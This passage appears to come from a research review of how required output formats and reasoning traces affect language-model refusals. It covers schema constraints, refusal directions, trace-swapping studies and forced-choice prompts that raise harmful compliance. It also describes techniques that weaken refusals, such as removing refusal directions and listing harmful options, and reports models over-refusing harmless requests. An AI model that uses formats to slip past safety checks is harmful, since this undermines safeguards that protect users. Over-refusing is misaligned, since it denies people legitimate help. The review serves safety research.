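Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of answers to the same question, one in free text and one in a required format. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of pairs, even though it included brackets and tags, and the median difference was 162 tokens. This is the broadest evidence that formats reduce written reasoning.

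Models got about a quarter of the questions they had answered correctly in free text wrong when they had to use the required format. This error rate was lowest where the answer's length hardly changed and passed 40% where the answer became much shorter or much longer. Some of these errors would have occurred anyway, because the models answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling.

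Fan's results for GPT-4o-mini on the hardest maths problems show how misleading a token count can be.

| Required output | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode, no schema | 51% | 436 |
| JSON with the detailed schema | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

The detailed schema produced the longest answers, at 852 tokens, but scored much lower than free text. Evidently many of those tokens did nothing to solve the problem. JSON mode cut the length by two-fifths, and its 9-point loss wasn't statistically significant.

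The forced function call is the clearest case of lost reasoning in the table. The model filled in the function's inputs without writing any reasoning first, and it solved 10% of the problems. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o-mini used the function only 8% of the time and scored 57%. GPT-4o, which often wrote out its reasoning and called the function in the same response, also scored 57%, about the same as in free text.

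Models can also lose most of their written reasoning without losing accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues asked models for algebraic expressions. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B got 42% right when it reasoned in free text first, using about 158 tokens. It still got 42% right when a grammar allowed it to write only the expression, using about 26 tokens.

Fan read 81 problems that a model had solved in free text but got wrong with the detailed schema. The model had left out part of the reasoning in 30 of them, made an arithmetic error in 22, and taken the wrong approach in 21. Haiku mostly left out steps, probably in part because it ran out of tokens. GPT-4o mostly kept its method but got the arithmetic wrong, so the format seems to have made its reasoning worse without making it much less complete.

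Required formats sometimes increase reasoning. On logic puzzles, Olmo 3.1 32B guessed without reasoning in 16% of its free-text answers, and a required reasoning field prevented this. With one version of the prompt, Nemotron 3 Nano's median answer grew from 160 tokens in free text to more than 2,000 in XML. Lee and colleagues treat these cases, which are rare in the data, as quirks of particular models. But the cases show that rigid formats don't always reduce reasoning, and they suggest that a field for concerns could draw out deliberation that a model would otherwise skip.

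### When there is nowhere to write

Banerjee and colleagues mathematically analysed a more basic problem, which arises when a format accepts only an answer. If a program accepts only "yes" or "no," the model has to produce its answer in one step. Because the model has a fixed number of layers, the number of operations it can do one after another in that step is also fixed, however long the question. Computer scientists describe this kind of computation with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve.

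Some yes-or-no questions seem to need more than a single step. One is whether a driver can get from one junction to another in a network of one-way streets. This problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. Unless TC⁰ and NL are the same, which most experts doubt, no model of this kind can solve it in a single step for networks of every size. The result holds for any format with a finite list of possible outputs.

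The limit doesn't apply if the format allows reasoning before the answer, because the model can use each token to record an intermediate step and then read it back. Banerjee and colleagues prove that for any step-by-step computation, some model can carry it out this way and still finish with a valid answer. They don't prove that an existing model will do so. The limit also doesn't apply to a JSON schema with a text field of unlimited length.

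Their software, CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, applies the mask until the closing marker, and then lifts it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 29% of the algebra problems right under the strict grammar and 38% with CRANE.

Fan's tests included an answer-only format, a JSON object containing a single number. With this format, GPT-4o's score fell from 56% to 17%, and adding one field for reasoning raised it to 59%. GPT-4o-mini lost about 5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost almost nothing or improved slightly. Since only an instruction required the format, those models may have written out their working anyway.

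### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If a format does harm by interfering with reasoning, letting the model reason before it formats its answer should undo the harm. Researchers have tried delaying the format in several ways.

Lee and colleagues tested two methods on the six open models. In the first, the model answered in free text and a second call formatted the answer. Accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. In the second, the model wrote a reasoning trace and then the formatted answer in a single call. Accuracy improved in 43 comparisons and worsened in 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. On maths, these formatted answers scored within about three points of the same models' free-text answers with thinking on. Thinking didn't help with writing tasks, where asking for LaTeX still made the prose worse.

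The traces changed little. Questions that produced long traces in free text also tended to produce long ones with a required format (a correlation of 0.72), and at most about 3% of sentences mentioned formatting. The correlation can't rule out a general shortening, because it would be just as high if every trace were a third shorter. The recovered accuracy is better evidence that enough of the reasoning remained.

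Fan asked for both stages in one response: solve the problem in ordinary language, then put the solution into JSON. The share of the loss that this recovers is

recovery = (delayed − simultaneous) ÷ (free text − simultaneous)

This is (82.0 − 54.3) ÷ (89.0 − 54.3), or about 80%, for Haiku and about 87% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o did better with delayed formatting than in free text, possibly because the two-stage prompt gave it more guidance than the short prompt.

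Those percentages probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because Fan's delayed prompt also asked for a much simpler JSON object than the detailed schema did. In a separate test, Haiku filled in a schema of similar size without delay and scored 86.0%, the same as in free text, so the simpler form might account for its whole recovery. GPT-4o-mini scored 47% with the same medium-sized schema and 57% with delayed formatting, so the delay seems to have helped it.

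A separate call isn't always necessary. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a logic system whose schema starts each part with a free-text reasoning field. Its accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary step-by-step reasoning on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

### What this implies for refusals

None of these experiments included harmful requests or counted refusals, so any conclusion about safety is an inference from maths and logic.

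The inference that a required format reduces reasoning is safest for one-digit replies and forced function calls with no free-text field. Without a reasoning trace, these formats leave no room for written deliberation, regardless of the accuracy results.

The evidence that required formats reduce reasoning is much weaker for JSON that starts with a text field. Many small open models do worse with such formats, but several stronger models don't, and the loss often disappears when the schema is short and the token limit is high. This evidence doesn't justify assuming that a request for JSON reduces a capable model's safety deliberation.

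Deciding to refuse may also take less reasoning than solving a competition problem. Recognising a dangerous request resembles classification, and Tam and colleagues found that formats preserved or improved performance on classification. It may take no more capacity than the school maths on which Fan found no loss. The sick-leave question is harder because it requires recognising that the records can't support an accusation and considering what happens to the person named. If formats reduce refusals by reducing reasoning, the effect should be larger for borderline questions like this one than for obvious requests for help with a crime.

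The reassuring result about masks may not carry over to safety. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues holds only if the correct answer is valid under the format, and it isn't when the model should decline but the schema has no option to do so.

Tests that delay formatting also need careful interpretation. If refusals returned in the two-call version, the cause could equally be the extra reasoning or the missing format instruction. The version with a reasoning trace is more informative because it keeps that instruction.

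## Whether reasoning is what produces refusals

A format that cuts reasoning short will reduce refusals only if the reasoning was producing them. Reasoning models often write that a request breaks a rule just before they decline it, but they may have been almost certain to decline before writing any of that. To test whether the reasoning produces the refusal, researchers have swapped one reasoning trace for another, cut traces short, turned reasoning off, and read models' internal activations during reasoning.

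### Refusals at the first token

A chat model without a reasoning trace starts its reply with the first token it writes, so any reasons it gives for refusing come too late to have caused the refusal. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work finding that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens.

The model still has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It does so in its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Researchers can measure this with the refusal direction. They run the model on requests it refuses and requests it accepts, then average the activations of each group at one layer. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

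r = μ_refused − μ_accepted

The reading for a new request is r̂ · x, where x is the request's activations and r̂ is r scaled to length 1. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. If the average activations were (3, 1) for refused requests and (1, 1) for accepted ones, r would be (2, 0) and r̂ would be (1, 0). A request with activations (2.5, 4) would then get a reading of 2.5, which is closer to the average reading for refused requests (3) than for accepted ones (1).

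*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a direction controls refusals or merely accompanies them, using two small chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Adding the direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests, and removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful ones. A single direction worked about as well as several.

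But when the prompt ordered the model to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear physics, five directions together couldn't reliably control the refusals. A direction built from harmful and harmless requests may therefore miss refusals that have other causes. The sick-leave question could draw both kinds of refusal, since a model might decline it because of the harm to an employee or just because the records don't contain the answer.

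The second premise is false for chat models that answer straight away, because they produce no written deliberation for a format to remove. A format can still make these models refuse less often by blocking or discouraging the opening words of a refusal. Researchers have used the refusal direction to look for such effects under forced choice and with tools.

### Swapping one trace for another

With a reasoning model, a researcher can keep the prompt and change the reasoning trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with four open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to reason through distillation, by imitating about 800,000 outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also learned from a larger model. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.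 It is the only one of the four explicitly trained to reason about safety policies.

The main set of 1,946 prompts came from five benchmarks and mixed plainly harmful requests with borderline ones. GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of these that the researchers added 500 more borderline prompts for this test. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces, and then five separate answers following each trace, for up to 25 answers in total. A judge model, which saw the answer but not the trace, scored each one from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full help):

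score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

Refusal is either 0 or 1, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1.

If the outcome is fixed before the trace begins, it shouldn't matter which trace the model happens to write. The researchers therefore compared the spread of scores for a prompt with the spread that remains once the trace is also fixed:

E[σ(sᵢ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ σ(sᵢ)

E[σ(sᵢⱼ)] = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/kᵢ) Σⱼ σ(sᵢⱼ)

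Here σ is the standard deviation, sᵢ is the list of all scores for prompt i, and sᵢⱼ is the list of scores for prompt i after trace j. There are n prompts, and prompt i has kᵢ traces.

Suppose 10 of the 25 answers to a prompt are helpful (scored 1) and the other 15 are refusals (scored 0). The standard deviation of all 25 scores is √(0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.49. If the ten helpful answers all come from two of the five traces, each trace always leads to the same outcome, so the standard deviation within a trace is 0 and the trace accounts for all of the variation. If each trace instead leads to two helpful answers and three refusals, the standard deviation within a trace is also 0.49, and none of the variation is due to the trace.

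| Model | Average score | Spread for a prompt | Spread for a prompt and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace cut the average spread by about half in the two DeepSeek models, by 38% in Qwen3-8B, and by 93% in GPT-OSS-20B. Some of the reduction is arithmetic. If one answer out of 25 scores 1 by chance and the rest score 0, the spread over all 25 is about 0.20, but the average spread within the five traces is only 0.08, because four of them have no spread. The averages therefore exaggerate the influence of the trace, at least in the models with the smaller reductions.

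Individual prompts are better evidence. For one request to the distilled Llama model, three traces led to refusal in all ten follow-up answers, while the other two led to full help in all ten. Such a clean split is very unlikely to happen by chance, so on prompts like this one the trace determines whether the model refuses. A prompt that always gets the same outcome is harder to interpret, because the outcome could be fixed before the trace begins, or the model could deliberate every time and reach the same conclusion.

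The researchers then looked for the point in the trace where the outcome settles. For each model, they sampled 32 prompts on which the trace clearly mattered, cut each trace after each sentence in turn, and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. If the ten endings lead to different outcomes, the outcome is still open at that point.

In the distilled Llama model, the endings mostly agreed after the first few sentences, often after just one. Opening sentences with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. For one request, 15 answers averaged 0.98 after one opening and 0.00 after another. The same openings had broadly similar effects on the distilled Qwen model, perhaps because both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The trace affects the outcome, but it would be odd to call this deliberation, because the effect seems to come from the wording of the first sentence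 and not from any weighing of the request.

GPT-OSS-20B's endings gradually converged over the trace, which is closer to what we would expect if the model were working out whether to help. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that a distilled model may learn the form of deliberation without its full function. But the two models also differ in size and safety training, so distillation may not be the reason. These 32 prompts are also not typical. For most prompts, GPT-OSS-20B's response was much the same whatever it wrote in its trace, with an average spread of only 0.045.

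Refusal is also harder to separate from the rest of what these reasoning models do. Removing the refusal direction made all four refuse less, but less reliably than in chat models, and their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30%.

### Training models to reason over a policy

OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, a four-step method it introduced in December 2024 for its o-series reasoning models (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024). OpenAI blamed earlier safety failures partly on models having to respond instantly, without time to reason through borderline cases. Earlier models also had to infer the rules from many labelled examples, without reading the rules themselves.

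1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It put the relevant safety policy in the system prompt, had the model reason and answer with the policy in view, filtered the results, and then deleted the policy from the prompts.
3. It trained the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the policy and reason about it unprompted.
4. It used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with a reward model that had access to the policy.

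The resulting model, o1, outperformed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless ones that sound dangerous. The second result matters because a model can refuse more harmful requests just by refusing more of everything. This is the strongest evidence for the second premise, but it is indirect, because o1 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides its safety reasoning and the comparison didn't include o1 with its reasoning trace removed.

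Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the policy reasoning of stronger teachers. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some of the unsafe behaviour of the models they started from. When a student gave a harmful answer on one try, it often gave safe answers on more than half of eight tries. The harmful answers usually came with reasoning too.

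Pathmanathan and Huang also found that a student's activations were closer to those of its original version when it gave an unsafe answer. Generating eight answers and keeping the one whose activations least resembled the original's cut harmful compliance by an average of 28–35%, depending on the benchmark. So a small model can write a plausible discussion of the policy and still answer as it would have before the training.

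Teaching a model to reason over policies can also make it too cautious. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained this way that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed." In the same example, a model trained to assess whether a request is harmful answered normally. This is only one case, but it shows how a model can apply a rule without considering what the user wants.

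Models can also learn to refuse without reasoning. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) compares versions of the reasoning model Deepthought-8B trained on different kinds of safety data. The version trained on bare refusals declined a harmful request with no reasoning in its output, while the version trained on reasoned refusals declined the same request with an explanation. An explanation given with a refusal therefore isn't evidence that the model needed that reasoning to refuse.

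Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of training more systematically in *Safety Tax*. They started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary Qwen chat model, and trained it on 1,000 refusals. One version learned from refusals with long reasoning traces, and the other from refusals with a short, fixed trace.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers | Average accuracy on reasoning tests |
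|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| After further training on long safety traces | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| After further training on short, fixed traces | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Learning to reason made the model much less safe, and the version with almost no safety reasoning in its training data became the safest. That version also lost about half its accuracy on the reasoning tests. Huang and colleagues didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, so its near-perfect safety score could be partly due to refusing too readily. Even so, the results don't fit the idea that a model must reason at length to refuse.

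### When the trace lowers safety

*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found that six models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were safer when their reasoning traces were shortened, the opposite of what we would expect if the traces produced refusals. It compared the models' normal traces with an empty trace, a very short one, and one that the software forced to continue past its natural end. The table gives the share of responses judged safe on about 310 harmful requests.

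| Distilled R1 model | Normal trace | Empty trace | Short trace | Forced long trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Every model was safest with an empty trace. On a second benchmark, of disguised harmful requests, the models scored 49–67% with normal traces and 89–99% with empty ones. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models have a strong safety "instinct" that their reasoning can undermine.

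Forced long traces were also safer than normal ones, so safety doesn't simply fall as traces get longer. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra length gives the model a chance to reconsider something unsafe it has already written. If so, deliberation can make these models safer, but their normal traces end too soon for this to happen.

The scoring exaggerates the advantage of an empty trace. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so a response could count as unsafe because of its trace alone, and an empty trace contains nothing to flag. They also scored the two parts separately, pooling the six models with DeepSeek-R1. On the first benchmark, 41.1% of responses were safe in both parts and 22.4% had an unsafe trace but a safe answer, so about 64% of answers were safe when the models reasoned normally. That is much higher than the table suggests, but still far below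 the scores for empty traces.

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in three of these distilled models and used it to design a training method. They recorded which requests were refused by a safe model (for example, a reasoning model with its trace turned off) and trained a small classifier to predict those refusals. They then used the classifier's predictions to train the reasoning model to decide whether to refuse before starting its trace. The trained model refuses harmful requests at once and reasons as usual about the rest.

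Across six models, compliance with harmful requests on one standard benchmark fell from 26–67% to 3–7%, while scores on maths and science tests changed little. A format that removed such a model's reasoning trace would have little effect on its refusals of clearly harmful requests, because the model no longer writes a trace for them.

### A refusal signal that disappears before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked inside reasoning models for the moment when a refusal is lost. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse:

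P(refusal | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the activations, the classifier learns w and b, and the sigmoid function turns the result into a probability. Like the refusal direction, w is a direction in the activations. The researchers applied the probe at every position from the start of the prompt to the end of the trace.

In models with poor safety records, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, then levelled off at about the same level as in safer models. It dropped sharply at the last few tokens of the trace, the fixed text that marks the end of thinking, and the model then complied with the request. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer models, including Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop, and in some the score rose at the end.

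This looks like deliberation that had no effect, but the probe leaves that uncertain. It was trained on refusals of harmful requests and compliance in ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect harmful topics. A high score in the middle of a trace could then mean that the model recognised the request as harmful, even if it was not going to refuse.

An intervention strengthens the result. The researchers identified attention heads (components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) that pushed the refusal score down at the cliff. Switching off 3% of the heads reduced harmful compliance to below 10%, so these heads were helping to prevent refusals, whatever the probe measures.

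In the pooled results of Jiang and colleagues, a safe trace preceded an unsafe answer in only 1.7% of responses on one benchmark and 6.5% on the other. Unsafe answers far more often followed traces that were already unsafe, so these models seldom wrote a sound objection and then ignored it. If Yin and colleagues are right, the activations still contained a signal for refusal while the model was already working on the harmful task in the text of its trace.

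Yin and colleagues also cut the reasoning traces short and made the models answer immediately. The refusal cliff shrank and refusals rose, consistent with the results for empty traces. A format that shortens the trace might therefore make a model with a refusal cliff safer, as long as the format still lets it refuse.

### Thinking on and off in the same model

Poorly aligned distilled models may be a special case. The most thorough test of other reasoning models is *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), which tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. Each model answered each prompt 32 times with thinking and 32 times without, and the researchers recorded whether it refused more than half the time.

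The majority outcome was the same with and without thinking for 70–97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Where the outcome changed, thinking made three of the models more likely to help with both harmful and harmless requests, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. No model improved on both kinds of prompt, so thinking changed how willing the models were to help without making them better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

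Of the four models, only GPT-OSS-20B has refusals that depend on its trace in the way the argument requires. It is also the only one that Yamaguchi and colleagues describe as having gone through deliberative alignment, but one model is not enough to establish that this training made the difference. If a format removed that trace, the model should comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. A study that counted only harmful compliance would miss the second effect.

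Ri and colleagues also found that they could often predict whether a model would refuse before it had written any reasoning. They used a probe on the activations at the first token of the trace. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it went on to answer, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84–95% of the time across the four models. The word at that position was almost useless as a predictor, so the information was in the activations and not in how the model began its trace.

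A prediction isn't proof that the trace does nothing. A plainly dangerous request might lead a model to write sound reasons for refusing every time, and a probe could predict the refusal even if the reasons were necessary. So the researchers also cut traces at different points and generated eight answers from each. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, their measure of disagreement is

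4q(1 − q)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. With 95% refusals, it is 0.19. After the first 20% of the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model, and it kept falling as more of the trace was included, so the rest of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

This seems to contradict the finding that GPT-OSS-20B decides gradually whether to refuse. But Yamaguchi and colleagues studied a small set of prompts chosen because the reasoning trace mattered, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a broad set. Both findings can be right if the model decides most requests almost immediately and only the unclear ones while reasoning.

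Traces that look deliberative can also mislead a reader. Ri and colleagues had other models label each sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral. Only 15–34% of traces switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance. Most of those switches (71–92%) had no significant effect on the answer, and about three-quarters came when the outcome was already nearly certain. When a switch did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does happen in these models, though rarely.

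Training meant to encourage safety reasoning didn't make such reasoning more common. One method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless prompts from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another, which used about 1,000 examples of reasoning over a policy, raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and made it refuse fewer harmless prompts. Apparently, adding outside policy reasoning to a model that already has its own can make the model less safe.

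Larger models have been studied less. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* compares thinking and non-thinking modes in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Switching modes changed the share of requests that each model itself declined by at most 1.5 percentage points. Thinking did change the wording of refusals in Qwen3-32B, where those without a reason fell from 18.3% to 8.9% and ethical explanations became more common. Because the model declined about as often without thinking, these explanations don't show that thinking made it more careful.

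The total number of refusals could stay stable even if thinking adds refusals for some requests and removes them for others. Still, the small difference makes it unlikely that turning off the trace would sharply reduce these models' refusals overall. Outside researchers can't repeat the trace-swapping experiments on Claude or GPT models because the companies don't share the full traces or the activations.

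Reasoning may matter more when a request is hard to judge. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) compares guard models, which are separate programs that classify requests and answers as safe or harmful. With the same underlying model and training data, the guards performed better when they reasoned before giving a verdict, especially on the harder benchmarks. This shows that written reasoning can help a model recognise harm it would otherwise miss, though it doesn't show that a chatbot's reasoning improves its refusals, because a guard's only task is to judge harm.

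### What a shorter trace would do to refusals

The effect of losing the trace depends on the model. A chat model that answers immediately has no trace to lose. Many models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 would probably refuse more, because their reasoning tends to lead them away from refusing. GPT-OSS-20B would probably refuse less, mainly on borderline requests. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, the overall refusal rate would hardly change, although nobody has shown what would happen on the most difficult requests.

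Deliberation is most likely to matter for requests like the sick-leave question, which contains no dangerous topic for a model to recognise at the first token. Most of the benchmarks in these studies consist of requests that are openly harmful or sound harmful, so they may understate the value of reasoning for such questions.

Turning off a trace is also different from imposing a rigid format. In the experiments with thinking turned off, the models could still answer in free text, so they could decline in their first sentence or write out their doubts before reaching a verdict. They could do neither in a form that accepts only an employee code. If a distilled R1 model named an employee in that form, the lack of a way to decline would explain this better than the lack of a trace, since these models normally refuse more without a trace.

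## Forced-choice answers

The strongest direct evidence that a format can reduce refusals comes from multiple-choice questions. A model that must answer A, B, C or D is constrained much like the model in the personnel program, which can return only an employee's code. Several teams have asked models the same questions with and without a list of options, and one team has examined the internals of two small models to see what happens to the refusal.

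### Recognising the safe option

The earliest of these studies, *Fake Alignment* (2023), tested whether models can pick out a safe answer, which isn't quite the same as refusing. Wang, Teng and colleagues wrote safety questions about topics such as privacy and fairness, each in an open and a multiple-choice version, and gave them to 14 chat models. Each model answered 85% to 100% of the open questions safely. Every multiple-choice question included a safe option, but scores on that version ranged from 96% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11% for MOSS-SFT.

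The models could handle multiple choice in general. On 100 science questions, they averaged 76% with options and 82% without. But these scores are not quite comparable with the safety results, because a model passed a safety question only if it chose the safe option in every order tested, and the paper describes no such rule for the science questions. A model that always picked the first option would fail every safety question but still answer some science questions correctly.

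Wang, Teng and colleagues think the models had learned what a safe reply to an open question looks like, and that this didn't carry over to another format. To test this, they trained two models on safe answers to the open questions, after which both answered every open question safely. On the multiple-choice versions, the share of safe answers rose only from 17% to 29% for one model and fell from 11% to 7% for the other. This supports the rival explanation that safety training never covered multiple-choice questions.

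*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) tested 13 models on 1,442 harmful requests. Given a request on its own, no model produced a harmful answer more than 2.7% of the time. *SG-Bench* then showed each model the request with a refusal and a harmful answer, and asked which was better. Failure rates ranged from 4% for Claude 3 Haiku to 66% for Llama-3-8B. The lack of a decline option can't explain these failures, because one of the two answers was a refusal.

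The scoring method explains some of the drop. Refusing to choose an answer counted as a failure, and such refusals accounted for 14 of the 32 percentage points that Llama-2-13B lost. They accounted for very little of the drop in the four other models that Mou and colleagues checked.

SG-Bench also provides early evidence against the idea that models fail because they have no room to reason. Under the standard prompt, models had to give only the option. When they had to reason first under a different prompt, 11 of the 13 failed more often, and Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate rose from 4% to 14%. Mou and colleagues suggest that harmful text a model writes while reasoning can bias its answer.

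Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found that identical items scored about 5–20 points differently in the two formats. Gringras attributes the gap to the different scoring methods, not to a change in the models' underlying safety, so it is important to check how each format was scored.

### When every option is harmful

Chen and colleagues had annotators write 300 how-to questions in Chinese, on subjects such as fraud, violence and surveillance, and give each one four harmful options and no safe one. Translators then produced English versions. Fourteen models answered every question in seven formats, and one of them, Qwen3-8B, did so both with and without thinking.

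GPT-4o judged the answers on two measures. The looser one, harmful compliance, counts answers that prefer or justify a harmful option. The stricter one counts only answers that give detailed harmful help, not bare option letters, generic explanations or answers that only warn the user. The table shows the stricter measure, averaged over all models.

| Format | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | 4.7% | 5.0% |
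| Options added | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 20.7% | 23.7% |
| Choice requested | 35.4% | 33.4% |
| Choice and explanation requested | 53.4% | 51.7% |
| More detail requested | 33.4% | 47.6% |
| Most detail requested | 31.6% | 44.1% |

Listing harmful options did little by itself. Most of the increase came as the prompt made it clearer that the model should choose one and explain why.

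These averages hide very large differences between models. The next table gives the English results on the same strict measure.

| Model | Open question | Choice and explanation | Most detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 32.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.3% | 62.0% | 29.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 64.0% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 91.7% | 91.0% |

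All six models almost always avoided giving harmful help when the question was open-ended, but this was a poor predictor of what they would do with a list of options. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 differ by less than a point in the first column but by 88 points in the second.

The strict measure excludes answers that give only a letter, such as "C", because they show the user only which option the model picked. In practice, the measure is looser than the paper's definition, which requires executable steps, concrete procedures or information that makes the harmful act substantially easier. The judge was also told to accept an explanation of why the chosen option would work. Some of the 53% may therefore be answers that justify a harmful choice without giving the user a usable plan. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of a sample of 300 answers, so the judging was consistent, but the criteria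 may still have been lenient.

The options themselves also contain much of the harmful content. To measure their effect, Chen and colleagues removed the options and asked GPT-4o to answer the question and explain its answer. Its harmful compliance on the Chinese questions fell from 31% to 9%. In another test, they kept the harmful question but replaced the four options with harmless ones. Detailed harmful help fell from 27–71% to 0–2% in four models, though the models still picked an option most of the time.

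The multiple-choice format alone doesn't make these models give harmful help. They mostly rank and explain harmful ideas that someone else supplied. But the near-zero result is partly due to the test's design, because a model that explains a harmless option has little opportunity to write anything harmful.

It is harder to tell which part of the instruction matters, since the formats differ in how much text they require as well as requiring a choice. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o to give only the option and no explanation, harmful compliance barely changed, from 31% to 30%. They conclude that the demand for an explanation matters less than the harmful options. But a bare letter shouldn't count as harmful compliance under their own rule, so either GPT-4o wrote more than it was told to, or the judge counted some answers that the rule excludes.

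GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely gave harmful answers in the second table, but they did much worse on questions written by models. Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 each write 300 more Chinese questions with harmful options. When asked for a choice and an explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 had a harmful compliance rate of 6% on the human-written questions and 56%, 96% and nearly 100% on the three new sets. GPT-5's rate reached 83% on the questions it had written itself.

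On that last set, just adding the options, without asking for a choice, raised Claude Sonnet 4's rate from 5% to 91%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of these questions may be milder or more ambiguous, and they didn't apply the strict measure to the answers. A low rate on the open versions also doesn't prove that the model refused, because it can answer a borderline question with lawful advice, which counts as neither a refusal nor harmful compliance.

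### More text, and more thinking

Many models became safer when the prompt asked for still more detail. In Chinese, Qwen3-Max's harmful compliance dropped from 66% to 20% with the first such request, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 78% to 6%. The effect was much weaker in English, where DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed.

This result is more likely to have occurred because a request for a concrete procedure resembles the openly harmful requests that models learn to refuse in training than because the model deliberates again once it has room to write. The prompts asked for the choice before the explanation, so a model that followed them had already chosen when it wrote its reasons. The previous step in the series had also asked for more text, and harmful help had gone up. The experiment can't confirm that the resemblance caused the result, because it never varied the amount of text separately from what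 the text had to contain.

Qwen3-8B provides a more direct test because the researchers could turn its thinking on and off without changing the prompt. If forced choice reduces refusals by removing deliberation, turning thinking on should restore many of them.

| Harmful compliance, Qwen3-8B | Chinese, thinking off | Chinese, thinking on | English, thinking off | English, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
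| Options added | 12.3% | 10.0% | 23.0% | 55.7% |
| Labelled as multiple choice | 38.3% | 33.3% | 63.7% | 95.0% |
| Choice requested | 64.3% | 58.0% | 76.3% | 99.3% |
| Choice and explanation requested | 96.0% | 86.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

In Chinese, thinking helped by 2 to 9 points. In English, it made the first three formats worse by 23 to 33 points.

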